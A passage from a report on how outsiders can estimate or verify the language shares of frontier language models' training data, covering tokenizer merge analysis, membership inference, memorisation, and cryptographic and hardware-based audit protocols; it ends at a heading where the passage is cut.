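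Developers might also come to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) trained models on a pool of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. With a large enough model and enough training, the unfiltered pool gave the best results. If that held for frontier models, audits of the raw archive would more accurately show what they were trained on. But the pool was less than a ten-thousandth of the size OpenAI reports for its corpus, and discarding text does more harm when the pool is so small.

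The archive gives outsiders one firm limit, on how much of a given kind of text a developer could have taken from it. If all of Common Crawl's crawls together contained 20 million words of Breton, not counting duplicates, a developer that took its Breton only from Common Crawl could not have trained on more than that, however it filtered, although it could have repeated the same text many times. There is no such limit on shares, because removing other text raises the share of whatever remains. For example, OSCAR's polluted share is higher than the 62% to 63% that Zhang and colleagues found in the raw crawls of February 2022 and 2023, the closest in date to that release.

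Common Crawl sets only a loose limit on how much text in each language the largest developers could have used, since they can add synthetic data and text from their own crawlers. A developer could make this limit useful by naming the crawls it used and reporting how much text in each language came from other sources. Neither disclosure would reveal its filters or sampling weights.

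## What a closed model reveals about its training data

An outsider who can't see a developer's training data can still study the finished model and, in some cases, its tokenizer. The most direct estimates of language shares for commercial models have come from tokenizers, but a tokenizer can be trained on different data from the model. Tests of the model itself avoid this problem, but they mostly show whether particular documents were in the training data rather than how much of it was in Arabic or Swahili.

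### The order of a tokenizer's merges

Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding, the method that Zhang's team used to find spam phrases in Chinese corpora. The program repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens and records the merges in order, because the finished tokenizer applies them in the same order to new text. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Data Mixture Inference* that this order reveals the mix of languages in the tokenizer's training text.

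Suppose the text contains only English and Swahili. In every 1,000 letters of English, "th" occurs 30 times, "wa" 8 times and "in" 24 times. In Swahili, the figures are 2, 38 and 10. If English makes up a fraction α of the text, then "th" occurs 2 + 28α times per 1,000 letters, "wa" 38 − 30α times and "in" 10 + 14α times. If the merge list begins with "th", then 2 + 28α is at least 38 − 30α, so α is at least 0.62. If "wa" comes next, ahead of "in", then 38 − 30α is at least 10 + 14α, so α is at most 0.64. The first two merges therefore put the English share between 62% and 64%.

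Hayase and colleagues applied the same reasoning to as many as 30,000 merges and 112 languages. They had only samples of text in each language, so usually no mixture satisfied every inequality exactly. Their program therefore finds the shares that violate the inequalities by the smallest total amount.

The researchers first tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. With 112 languages, the typical error was about 0.014 percentage points. Separating kinds of English, such as books and web pages, was harder because they share most of their vocabulary, and the typical error for five sources was about 1.3 points. The error also rose when the samples matched the tokenizer's data poorly. When Wikipedia articles stood in for web pages in ten languages, it was about 1.7 points, more than a hundred times as large as with matching samples.

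The team then estimated the mix behind published commercial tokenizers, measured in bytes:

| Tokenizer | English text | Code | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99% | 1% | under 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 63% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| Claude (first two generations) | 39% | 58% | 4% |
| Llama | 49% | 19% | 32% |
| Gemma | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral NeMo | 35% | 18% | 47% |

Some of these results match what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI filtered GPT-2's data to keep only English. Meta listed only languages in Latin or Cyrillic script for Llama's Wikipedia data, and the method found no Chinese, Arabic or Hindi in Llama's tokenizer. For GPT-4o, it found 68 languages with at least 0.1% each. After English, French had the largest share at 2.9%, while Arabic had 1.6% and Hindi 1.4%. Excluding code, English made up about 42% of GPT-4o's text, close to its usual estimated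 share of web pages.

Nobody outside the companies knows how accurate these figures are, because they were estimated using public samples of web pages, books and code instead of the companies' own data. An error of 1.7 points would make the figure for Arabic meaningless, but it would hardly affect the conclusion that GPT-4o's tokenizer was trained on far more non-English text than GPT-3.5's. The figures also depend on the unit of measurement. Hindi's share of the letters was smaller than its share of the bytes, because a Hindi letter usually takes three bytes and an English letter takes one.

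A more serious problem is that developers don't have to train the tokenizer on the same mix as the model. Meta reported that about 67% of Llama's pretraining data came from Common Crawl and 4.5% from books, but Hayase's team estimated that its tokenizer's training data was 11% web text and 23% books. They suspect that Meta chose more books because books use more standard vocabulary. Llama 3's tokenizer reuses GPT-3.5's 100,000 merges and adds 27,744 new ones, which the team traced to data that was about 48% non-English. Meta reported that 8% of Llama 3.1's training mix was multilingual text. Meta was apparently adding tokens for languages that GPT-3.5's merges handled poorly, so the new merges reveal very little about how much text in each language the model was trained on.

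Reused tokenizers can also be out of date. GPT-3 reused GPT-2's tokenizer, and GPT-4 reused GPT-3.5's. If a 2026 model still used GPT-4o's tokenizer, the estimates above would describe text that OpenAI had chosen by 2024.

Anyone who releases a model for download, as DeepSeek does, has to release its tokenizer too, because nobody could run the model without it. Companies that sell access to closed models sometimes publish their tokenizers so that customers can estimate costs, which depend on the number of tokens. OpenAI published the tokenizers for GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Anthropic published the one for its first two generations of Claude but switched to a closed one with Claude 3. Google's Gemma uses a subset of the tokenizer for Google's closed model, Gemini. Hayase's team thinks Google made the subset by cutting off the end of the merge list, in which case the Gemma estimates would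 also apply to Gemini.

This evidence could refute a developer's claim that its data was, say, 10% Arabic, provided the developer had also said that it trained the tokenizer on a random sample of the corpus. Otherwise, the developer could attribute any mismatch to differences between the tokenizer's training data and the model's. The public summaries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic contain no language shares to compare with an estimate.

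### Testing whether a document was in the data

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to the texts it is trained on, so a text with an unusually high probability may have been one of them. The simplest test statistic is perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −ln p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token. If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had assigned each token a probability of 1/4.

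Some texts, such as standard legal notices, are predictable whether or not the model has seen them. Stronger tests therefore compare the model with a reference model that never trained on the text, and use the difference between the two as the score.

The tester must also decide how high a document's score must be to flag it as training data, and any threshold will wrongly flag some documents that were not in the corpus. Suppose a test catches 3.8% of training documents with a false-positive rate of 1%, and one in 500 of the documents tested was in the corpus. Out of a million documents, it would flag 76 of the 2,000 training documents and 9,980 of the others, so more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false positives. If half the documents tested were in the corpus, about 79% of the flagged documents would be training documents.

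In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested, under very favourable conditions, whether documents used in training can be identified. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched on source, length and difficulty, and randomly added one document from each pair to the training data. They then reran the last 50 billion tokens of the pretraining of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute's own run, identical except for those insertions, was the reference. No outsider has such a good reference for a frontier model. Without any reference, the best test in the study did little better than chance. It scored a random training document higher than a random unseen one 56.6% of the time (an AUC of 0.566), compared with 50% for guessing.

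Earlier results that looked much better were often artefacts of how the test documents were chosen. Many studies used old documents as training data and recent ones as unseen data, and programs that never used the model could tell them apart by topic and wording. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes how Duan and colleagues avoided this in 2024 by using The Pile's own held-out documents. Their tests did barely better than chance on the Pythia models, an open family of up to 12 billion parameters trained on The Pile. *CheckMIABench* (2026) found similarly limited success on a cleaned-up split of the same corpus. The usual explanation, given for example in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), is that larger models are trained on more text with fewer passes over it, so they adapt less to any single document.

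More computing power improves membership inference attacks, but only up to a point. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models on parts of C4 and used 128 for each attack. When they trained the target models in the usual way, with one pass over the data, the AUC never reached 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model, which had a billion parameters. Ten passes raised the AUC to about 0.8 for a smaller model, but developers rarely train that way on web text.

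Some kinds of training data are much easier to detect than others. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 tests on OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The best average AUC was 0.68, reached by two methods. One of them, among the oldest and simplest, divides the model's loss on a text by the text's compressed size. On collections of school-style maths problems, the better tests averaged 0.86. For one such collection, the figure was close to 1 on the 32-billion-parameter version of the newer OLMo 3. The tests were also fragile. When the training documents no longer matched the unseen ones in quality, date and vocabulary, the AUC moved by up to 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down.

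#### Evidence from a whole collection

A test that is nearly useless for one document can work well for a set of documents. In Banaei's experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. When the only reference was an earlier published version of the model, the test needed 87 pairs.

In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) combine both kinds of test and control the errors. They split each document into chunks, calculate several membership scores for each chunk and merge them into one, using weights learned from documents known to be in or out of the training data. They then compare each chunk's score with those of chunks from documents known to be absent to get a p-value, which is the probability of a score at least that high if the model had never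 seen the chunk.

A model may have retained only a few passages of a long document, and a simple average of the passages' p-values would hide the evidence from them. The framework therefore converts each p-value p to cot(πp) before averaging. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0 and one of 0.001 becomes about 318, so one passage with a very low p-value can dominate the document's score.

Finally, the auditor compares that score with those of other unseen documents. If only one of 99 scores at least as high, the document's p-value is (1 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.02. To test a collection, the auditor measures how far its scores differ from those of the unseen documents, then repeatedly shuffles documents between the two groups to see how often chance produces as large a difference. To name individual documents, the auditor applies the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to their p-values, which limits the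 expected share of false accusations to a chosen level, here 10%. With 50 documents, naming just one would require a p-value of 0.002 or less, and therefore at least 499 unseen documents for comparison.

The four case studies covered books, scientific papers, synthetic educational text and medical questions with answers. The books study used excerpts from 165 books and treated the 105 published by 2021 as probable training data and the 60 from 2023 as unseen. This is the design by date that has misled other studies, and age could explain some of any difference it found. The other three rest on firmer knowledge of what the models had read:

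| Data | Model | Passes over the data | Caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Training documents named when they are half the collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | About one | 15.6% | Under 10% |
| Synthetic text | Pythia, 2.8 billion, trained further on this text | Ten | 15.2% | Under a third |
| Medical questions and answers | Llama 3.2, 3 billion, trained further on these records | Two | 53.5% | About 75% |

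Perplexity alone detected 4.2% of the scientific papers. Testing collections worked far better than testing single papers. When half the papers in a collection had been in the training data, the test detected this about 75% of the time for collections of 30 papers and every time for collections of 100.

The error control holds only if the unseen comparison documents resemble the ones being tested. When Niu's team gave the medical test a comparison set with too many long answers, the share of false positives rose above 10% in collections of mostly unseen documents. Banaei's team compared 13 arXiv papers that the model was not trained on with posts from Stack Exchange, and the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

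To apply the framework to a frontier model, an auditor needs the probability that the model assigns to each token of a text the auditor supplies. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for an open-weight model, but a closed model's developer has to provide them. The auditor also needs some documents already known to be in the training data. Niu's team suggests getting them from the developer or using public texts that most companies probably train on.

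Membership inference is best suited to refuting claims that something is absent from the training data. DeepSeek stated that it trained V3's base version without any synthetic data. An auditor could download the model and test it on a synthetic dataset published before the training began, with similar, newly generated text for comparison. A positive result would be strong evidence against the company's statement. But if an auditor tested Claude on a hundred Breton articles and detected none of them, this would not refute Anthropic's claim that its data includes Breton, because the test could have missed them or Anthropic could have used other Breton texts.

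### Text that models reproduce

Sometimes a model reproduces a long passage of its training data word for word, which is easier for a court or a journalist to understand than a p-value. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models on eleven books still in copyright. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of two books almost word for word, but most of the experiments recovered 10% or less of a book.

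The length of the passage matters, because a capable model can guess short, predictable phrases. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it reproduced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.5% of the passages in its training data, but also for 1.8% of comparable passages it had never seen, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was probably just good prediction. Cooper's team recommends always making this comparison and counting a passage as memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than it would give comparable unseen text.

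Reproduced text can also indicate which source a developer used. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) collected passages of books that three companies' models had reproduced, and searched for them in two corpora derived from Common Crawl, which together contain more than 8 trillion tokens. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words were in neither corpus, while 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or LibGen, two large collections of complete books. The developers therefore probably trained on whole copies rather than only excerpts posted online. This would be strong evidence against a developer's claim that all its data came from the open web.

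A model's failure to reproduce a text is weak evidence that the text was not in its training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. At 1%, an auditor who tried 100 independent passages from the training data would have a 37% chance of recovering none of them. Hayes and colleagues found that even documents flagged by a strong membership test can be almost impossible to recover. Of the 1,000 documents with the highest scores, 713 had been in the training data, but a 90% chance of recovering even the easiest one would have required about 230,000 attempts.

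An auditor also cannot estimate the share of each kind of text in the training data by counting what a model reproduces. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) checked the output of three open models against their complete training corpora. When the models wrote without a prompt, or from a single common word, they often reproduced as much training text as when they were given real training documents to continue. Most of the reproduced text was licences, computer code and templates that occur many times in the data. An auditor who treated this output as a sample of the corpus would mostly be measuring which texts the developer had not deduplicated.

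*Shared Path* (2025) examined memorisation in 95 languages and found that, after accounting for similarities between languages, those with fewer training tokens tend to be memorised more. A plausible reason is that a model has fewer texts in a small language from which to learn general patterns. So a model that reproduced more Breton than French may still have trained on less Breton.

### From known documents to a language's share

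An auditor could still try to estimate how much Swahili a corpus contains by running a membership test on 1,000 Swahili articles. The same correction applies as for language labels, with the detection rate in place of recall. With Banaei's detection rate of 3.8% and false positive rate of 1%, 24 flagged articles would imply that (2.4 − 1)/(3.8 − 1), or half, of the 1,000 articles were in the corpus. But sampling error could have put the count anywhere from about 15 to 33, which would give estimates from 18% to 82%.

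The detection rate is also unlikely to be the same in every language. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) found the clearest separation between training and unseen text in English and the greatest overlap in French. If the test caught 7.6% of Swahili training documents rather than 3.8%, the same 24 flags would imply that only about 21% of the articles were in the corpus. To measure the Swahili rate, an auditor would need Swahili documents known to be in the corpus.

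Unseen documents also become more predictable when a model trains on similar ones. In Banaei's experiment, the tokens of arXiv papers that the model hadn't trained on became about 4.3% more probable on average, apparently because it had trained on other arXiv papers. Training on a paper itself added only about another 2.3%. An unseen Swahili article could therefore look like training data if the model had trained on a lot of Swahili news. Banaei's team also found that the size of the effect didn't follow the amount of text that each source had contributed, so an auditor can't use it to work out what share of the corpus is Swahili.

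Repetition causes a similar confusion. The test caught 6% of the arXiv papers that appeared once in the model's training data and 79% of those that appeared eight times. If a developer repeated its Swahili documents many times during training, an auditor would see many flags even if the corpus contained few such documents.

Even a perfect test of whether a document was in the corpus would only measure the fraction of the auditor's list that was included. An auditor can list only documents that somebody has already found, and whatever made them easy to find, such as links from other sites, usually made them easier for a crawler to find. Suppose there are 10,000 Swahili pages on well-known sites, of which the corpus includes 80%, and 190,000 elsewhere, of which it includes 10%. The corpus then has 8,000 + 19,000 = 27,000 Swahili pages. An auditor whose list came from the well-known sites would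 find 80% of it in the corpus. Applying that rate to all 200,000 pages would give an estimate of 160,000, which is about six times too high.

To correct for this, the auditor would need a random sample of all the Swahili text the developer could have used, including licensed and synthetic text, and the total amount of that text. Calculating Swahili's share of the corpus would also require the size of the whole corpus, which OpenAI gives only as more than 10 trillion tokens. Without this information, the Swahili documents that the auditor has identified in the corpus can only establish a minimum amount of Swahili text, not its share.

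### Estimating proportions from a model's output

Property inference aims to estimate a fact about a whole training set, such as the proportion of women among the patients in a set of medical conversations, without relying on lists of documents. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) tested two ways of doing this on language models that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller, specialised dataset.

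An investigator can estimate what proportion of a model's training data has a given property in two ways. The first is to have the model write many texts and count how many have the property. The second uses shadow models, which the investigator trains on datasets with known proportions. For example, the investigator might train one on data with 30% women, one with 50% and one with 70%, record how often each uses certain words, and fit a rule that predicts the proportion from the word frequencies. Applying this rule to the target model's output gives an estimate of the unknown proportion. One study found that such methods can recover facts about a fine-tuning dataset that its owner wanted to keep confidential.

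The shadow-model approach is impractical for frontier models. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) notes that the computing and memory requirements become very hard to meet for complex models. An outsider would have to train several models comparable to the target, each on trillions of tokens with a different mix of languages. The outsider would also have to guess the developer's filters and sampling weights, because different choices could change the word frequencies as much as a different language mix would.

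Counting the languages in a model's output takes much less work, and in principle a model that has only been through pretraining should use languages in roughly the proportions it learned. But many users generate text with the "temperature" set below 1, which distorts those proportions by making the model favour likely options even more. Suppose a model begins 90% of its texts in English and 10% in other languages. At a temperature of 0.7, each probability is raised to the power 1/0.7, then rescaled so that they add up to 1, and the share of other languages falls to about 4%. A tester who controls the settings can avoid this by setting the temperature to 1.

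Companies mostly sell chatbots, however, and a chatbot usually answers in the language of the question. Alignment, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and decline some requests, also changes what the model tends to write. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) argues that it protects against this kind of inference. If a chatbot wrote 5% of its unprompted stories in Spanish, the figure would reflect the examples its developer used for alignment at least as much as the pretraining corpus.

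Property inference could be useful for checking a claim about a small fine-tuning dataset, such as one a hospital used to adapt an open model, if the auditor has the original model for comparison. An estimate for a frontier model's corpus would depend so heavily on later training that the developer could easily dismiss it.

### Performance gaps between languages

The easiest evidence to collect is how well a model works in each language, since anyone with access can test it. In the CommonLID tests, GPT-5 was much worse at recognising African languages than widely supported ones, while the small classifier GlotLID did well on both. These results are consistent with GPT-5 having been trained on little text in the African languages. But recognising a language is a narrow skill, and a model could confuse the names of two related languages while performing well in both.

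Hayase's team found that performance can be a poor predictor of data shares, even in a simple system. A tokenizer packs more text into each token in languages that were common in its training data. The team tried to estimate the shares of ten languages from this efficiency alone, after adjusting for some languages being inherently easier to compress. The typical error was about 7 percentage points, when the average share was 10%. At a given level of efficiency, the true share could vary by up to a factor of ten. A language model's performance depends on many more things than a tokenizer's efficiency does, so estimates based on it would probably be less accurate.

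A model's scores in a language depend partly on its tokenizer. If the tokenizer splits Swahili words into more pieces than English words, the model has to predict more tokens to write the same sentence. This can lower its Swahili scores even when it was trained on plenty of Swahili. Scores also depend on the total size of the corpus, which determines how much text a given share amounts to. Models can carry over what they learn from related languages, so a model is likely to do better in a small Romance language than in an equally rare language with no close relatives in the data.

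Developers can also improve a model's performance in a language after pretraining. For example, a model might answer 80% of a set of questions correctly in English and 55% in Swahili. Adding Swahili conversations and machine-translated exercises to the last stage of training could raise the Swahili score to 70%. This would shrink the gap from 25 points to 10 without any change to the pretraining corpus.

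Comparisons between regions are even harder to interpret. A model that does poorly on questions about Kenyan local government may have been trained on few Kenyan sources, or the relevant documents may never have been online. A model that does well on the same questions could have learned the answers from English-language reports written in London.

Performance tests can directly refute claims about performance. Google says its models are trained to work with a breadth of languages, including the EU's official ones, and that would be hard to defend if a model couldn't write a coherent paragraph in Maltese. Good results can support a claim that the training data covered a language. A model that writes fluent Breton has almost certainly trained on some Breton, although a fluency test can't show whether it trained on a million words written by Breton speakers or a million produced by machine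 translation.

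## Checking private data with the developer's cooperation

Tests of a finished model can sometimes show that a document was in its training data, but they can't reliably show how much of the data was in Arabic or Swahili. The developer can count this directly, and several methods would let an outsider check the count while the corpus stays private. Researchers have mostly tried these methods on data and models far smaller than a frontier developer's. The hardest part is proving that the data an auditor checked is the data the developer trained the model on.

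### Running a program on data the evaluator can't read

An outsider can write a program and have the developer run it. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a trial of this approach. OpenMined is a non-profit that builds privacy software, and its partner, EleutherAI, is a research group that publishes open language models. EleutherAI acted as the developer. It hosted more than 200,000 documents, drawn from two public collections and a private one from the UK's AI Safety Institute that was rich in text about three microbes. The evaluator had to find out whether the dataset contained information on these microbes, which stood in for more dangerous ones. The trial had five steps:

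1. The evaluator studied mock data, which had the same structure as the real documents but invented contents.
2. The evaluator wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data.
3. EleutherAI reviewed the code and could have asked for changes before approving it.
4. OpenMined's software, PySyft, ran the approved program on the real documents.
5. EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary, so the evaluator never saw the documents.

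The program flagged about 60 documents. For "subtilis", part of the name of a soil bacterium, its precision and recall were both 79%. For "influenza", precision was 21% and recall was 57%. For "RSV", a respiratory virus, they were 11% and 60%. The partners could calculate these figures because they already knew which documents were relevant. Nobody would know this for a real corpus, so OpenMined advises evaluators to measure a program's accuracy before they submit it.

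Counting languages would suit this arrangement better than searching for microbes. The program could run a language classifier over every document and return one total per language, which would reveal almost nothing about any single document. But speakers of each language would have to read some of the pages to check how often the labels were right. The evaluator would also have to trust that the developer had run the program, unaltered, on its real corpus. OpenMined left proving this to future work.

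### Checking a record of the training

Even an honest count describes only the dataset the developer chose to query. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check which data produced a model, called "proof-of-training-data". The developer gives an auditor the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The auditor could rerun the training between two checkpoints and compare the results, but rerunning all of it would take as much computation as the original training.

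Choi and colleagues therefore use a test that needs less computation, based on the same effect as membership inference. A model predicts text it has trained on better than other text, and this advantage is greatest just after the training and then fades. For each stretch of training between two checkpoints, the auditor takes 1% of the documents the developer says it used and measures how much better the later checkpoint predicts them than the earlier one.

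The same measurement limits how much data the developer could have skipped. Suppose the auditor finds the level of improvement that a tenth of unseen documents fall below. If the developer trained on the whole stretch, very few of its documents should fall below that level. If 3% do, the developer skipped at most about 30% of the stretch, because about a tenth of the skipped documents should fall below it. An auditor interested in Swahili could test only the Swahili pages, which might reveal that the developer had skipped them even if they made up 0.1% of the corpus.

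A dishonest developer could also work backwards from a finished model and invent data that appears to produce it. To prevent this, the method uses a code computed from the dataset to set both the model's random starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character of the data changes both, so a forger would have to find a matching dataset by trial and error.

Choi and colleagues simulated several kinds of false record, mostly on a version of GPT-2 that they trained themselves. They also named some that the method would miss, without trying them:

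| False record | Result |
|---|---|
| Two training runs joined together | Caught. The weights jump at the join, and the model shows no memory of data from before it. |
| Checkpoints invented by averaging two real ones | Caught. The model shows no memory of the data it supposedly just saw. |
| 5%, 50% or 95% of the data left out | Flagged for the auditor to rerun |
| 50% more data of the same kind, or 5% more of a different kind, in one stretch | Caught. The weights move unusually far, though the memory test misses it. |
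| A modest amount of extra data in a few stretches | Not tried, but would be missed |
| Small direct changes to the weights | Not tried, but would be missed |

The tests required about 1.3% as much computing as training, plus the computing needed to rerun any suspicious stretches. For a $100 million training run, 1.3% would be $1.3 million. But the GPT-2 run used only 8.8 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the minimum that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra. Encouragingly, the memory effect was stronger in larger models, but it was weaker near the end of training.

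The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, because the developer can't list that data in advance. The auditor also has to see the data, the weights and the code. Choi and colleagues suggest that the auditor could hold only hashes, which are codes computed from these files, and examine the originals on a secure computer.

Later work has added attacks and defences. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a developer could cheat in the training code, for example by using an objective that pulls the model towards another model it had trained in secret. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer first fixes its evidence, and public randomness then picks which stretches of training a committee reruns. Because the developer doesn't know which stretches will be picked, it has to keep the whole record accurate. In *Training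 Witnesses* (2026), the trainer produces a proof record during training. Checking this record takes much less work than a full rerun, though the work still grows in proportion to the length of the run.

### Proving a fact about the data

An auditor who only needs to know one group's share of the training data doesn't have to see the documents. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) tested two ways for a developer to prove such a share, partly with Article 10 of the EU's then-draft AI Act in mind.

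Their method that needed less computation was property inference with 1,000 shadow models, in which a program estimates a group's share of the training data from a model's weights instead of its output. It worked well at the extremes, such as data with no women, but poorly in between. When they set the program to accept 5% of false claims, it accepted only 13% of true claims that women made up about half of a census dataset. A developer could also fool it by slightly altering the model's weights. Training the program on altered models mostly fixed this, but for some proportions it still accepted up to 35% of altered models.

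The other method uses secret sharing, in which two independent servers count records that neither can read. Suppose a Swahili document counts as 1 and any other document as 0, and the servers drop the thousands from every sum. The developer splits each value into two random-looking numbers and sends one to each server:

| Document | True value | Sent to server A | Sent to server B |
|---|---|---|---|
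| Swahili | 1 | 417 | 584 |
| English | 0 | 250 | 750 |
| Swahili | 1 | 903 | 98 |
| Total, without the thousands | 2 | 570 | 432 |

Adding 570 and 432 gives 1,002, and dropping the thousand leaves 2, the number of Swahili documents. Neither server learns which documents are in Swahili unless the two collude.

Counting this way required the servers to exchange only about 0.01 GB of data. To prove that the model came from the same data, the servers also had to train it without seeing the data. This took 18 to 35 minutes and up to 1,438 GB of traffic, for networks with only three small layers. The servers also count whatever values the developer sends, without checking them. Census records already state each person's sex, but a developer would have to assign the language labels itself, and it could falsely send a 1 for an English page.

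#### Secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner can't read or alter through ordinary software. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes how such a chip signs a measurement of the software it has loaded, so a remote party can confirm which program is running. A developer could run a published language-counting program over its corpus this way and release the totals with the signature. This would fill much of the gap OpenMined left.

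Training in this way is harder because the protected areas on most older machines are in the main processor, while training needs graphics chips (GPUs). *Towards TEE-Certified DP* therefore uses fast, unprotected GPUs for most of the computation and rechecks random parts of it in the protected area. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer systems that reduce this problem by extending the protection to the GPUs and encrypting the links between them. *PAL\*M* (2026) uses combined processor and GPU protection to follow a dataset through processing and training. It keeps a running hash that doesn't depend on the order of the documents, so the dataset can still be tracked after shuffling.

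Someone with physical access to a machine can break this kind of protection. *PAL\*M* cites an attack called TEE.fail, which does this by tapping the connection between the processor and memory. This is a serious weakness in an audit, because the developer being checked usually controls the building where the machines are. An auditor could reduce the risk by using machines in a data centre that neither side owns.

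#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system that comes close to what an auditor would want for checking each language's share of the training data. The developer commits to its dataset and weights, proves that the weights came from training on that dataset, and later answers auditors' questions with further proofs. An auditor could ask, for example, how many documents a given classifier labels as Swahili.

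The obstacle is the time it takes to generate proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) reports that one earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi's GPT-2 run would take about 188 days.

Proofs are more practical for fine-tuning, which can leave most of the model unchanged. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves that the updates to a small add-on to a language model were correct. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) reduces computation by binding a model to approved datasets without proving every training step.

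Liang and colleagues have the developer prove how the finished model performs, not how it was trained. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. An auditor could use this method to establish that a hidden model predicts Swahili much worse than English, but such gaps are weak evidence about the training data.

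The largest tests so far are still small by frontier standards:

| Method | What the outsider learns | Largest test |
|---|---|---|
| Remote program (OpenMined) | A summary of the result | About 200,000 documents |
| Checks on a training record (Choi and colleagues) | Whether the declared data fits the checkpoints | 1 billion parameters |
| Secret sharing (Duddu and colleagues) | A group's share, and that the model came from that data | Three-layer networks |
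| Zero-knowledge proof of a model's score (Liang and colleagues) | How well the model predicts chosen texts | 13 billion parameters |

The largest figure in the table belongs to the method that proves least about the data.

### Committing to a corpus and sampling it

A random sample is enough to estimate the main languages' shares, provided the developer can't choose it or prepare for it. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a protocol called NoCherry that meets this condition. They designed it mainly for private test questions but list the origin of training data among its uses. Adapted to a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, it could work like this:

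1. **Commit.** After filtering, the developer cuts the corpus into 10 billion passages of 1,000 tokens. It lists a passage three times if it plans to train on it three times, so the list reflects the sampling weights. For each entry it computes a short code from the passage and some secret random digits. It then combines the codes in pairs, and the results in pairs, until a single code remains. This is a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the contents without revealing them. The developer publishes it before training, along with its claimed language shares.
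2. **Register.** Several independent servers record when the commitment arrived and sign receipts.
3. **Draw.** A few seconds later, a network of independent organisations emits a random number that none of them could predict. A fixed formula turns this number and the commitment into 10,000 entries on the list, and anyone can check the calculation.
4. **Open.** The developer shows the auditor those passages in a secure room, with the codes that connect each one to the published commitment. Any passage it can't produce counts as a failure.
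5. **Label.** Two speakers of the language label each passage without seeing the developer's label.
6. **Publish.** The auditor publishes the shares and their margins of error, but not the passages.

NoCherry itself publishes a code for every passage, which would take 670 GB for this corpus at 67 bytes each. Karamuk and colleagues leave the version with a single combined code to future work. A laptop in their tests processed 400 MiB a second, so at four bytes a token it could compute the codes for the whole corpus in a little over a day. One person working at the slowest speed of Kreutzer's volunteers could label 10,000 short excerpts in 200 hours.

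The published result might look like this, with invented figures:

| Language | Passages out of 10,000 | Estimated share | Range at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5,210 | 52.1% | 51.1% to 53.1% |
| Arabic | 210 | 2.1% | 1.8% to 2.4% |
| Swahili | 12 | 0.12% | 0.06% to 0.21% |
| Breton | 0 | None found | Under 0.03% |

The check would settle claims about large languages. If a developer claimed 2.1% Arabic and the true share was 1.2%, the sample would contain about 120 Arabic passages instead of about 210, far too few for chance to explain. It would settle very little about Breton, because a 0.03% share is 3 billion tokens of this corpus but only about 3 passages in the sample. For small languages, the developer could include its own language label for each passage in the commitment. The random number could then also be used to pick 400 passages labelled Breton, and Breton speakers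 would check how many really were.

### Ways to cheat the protocol

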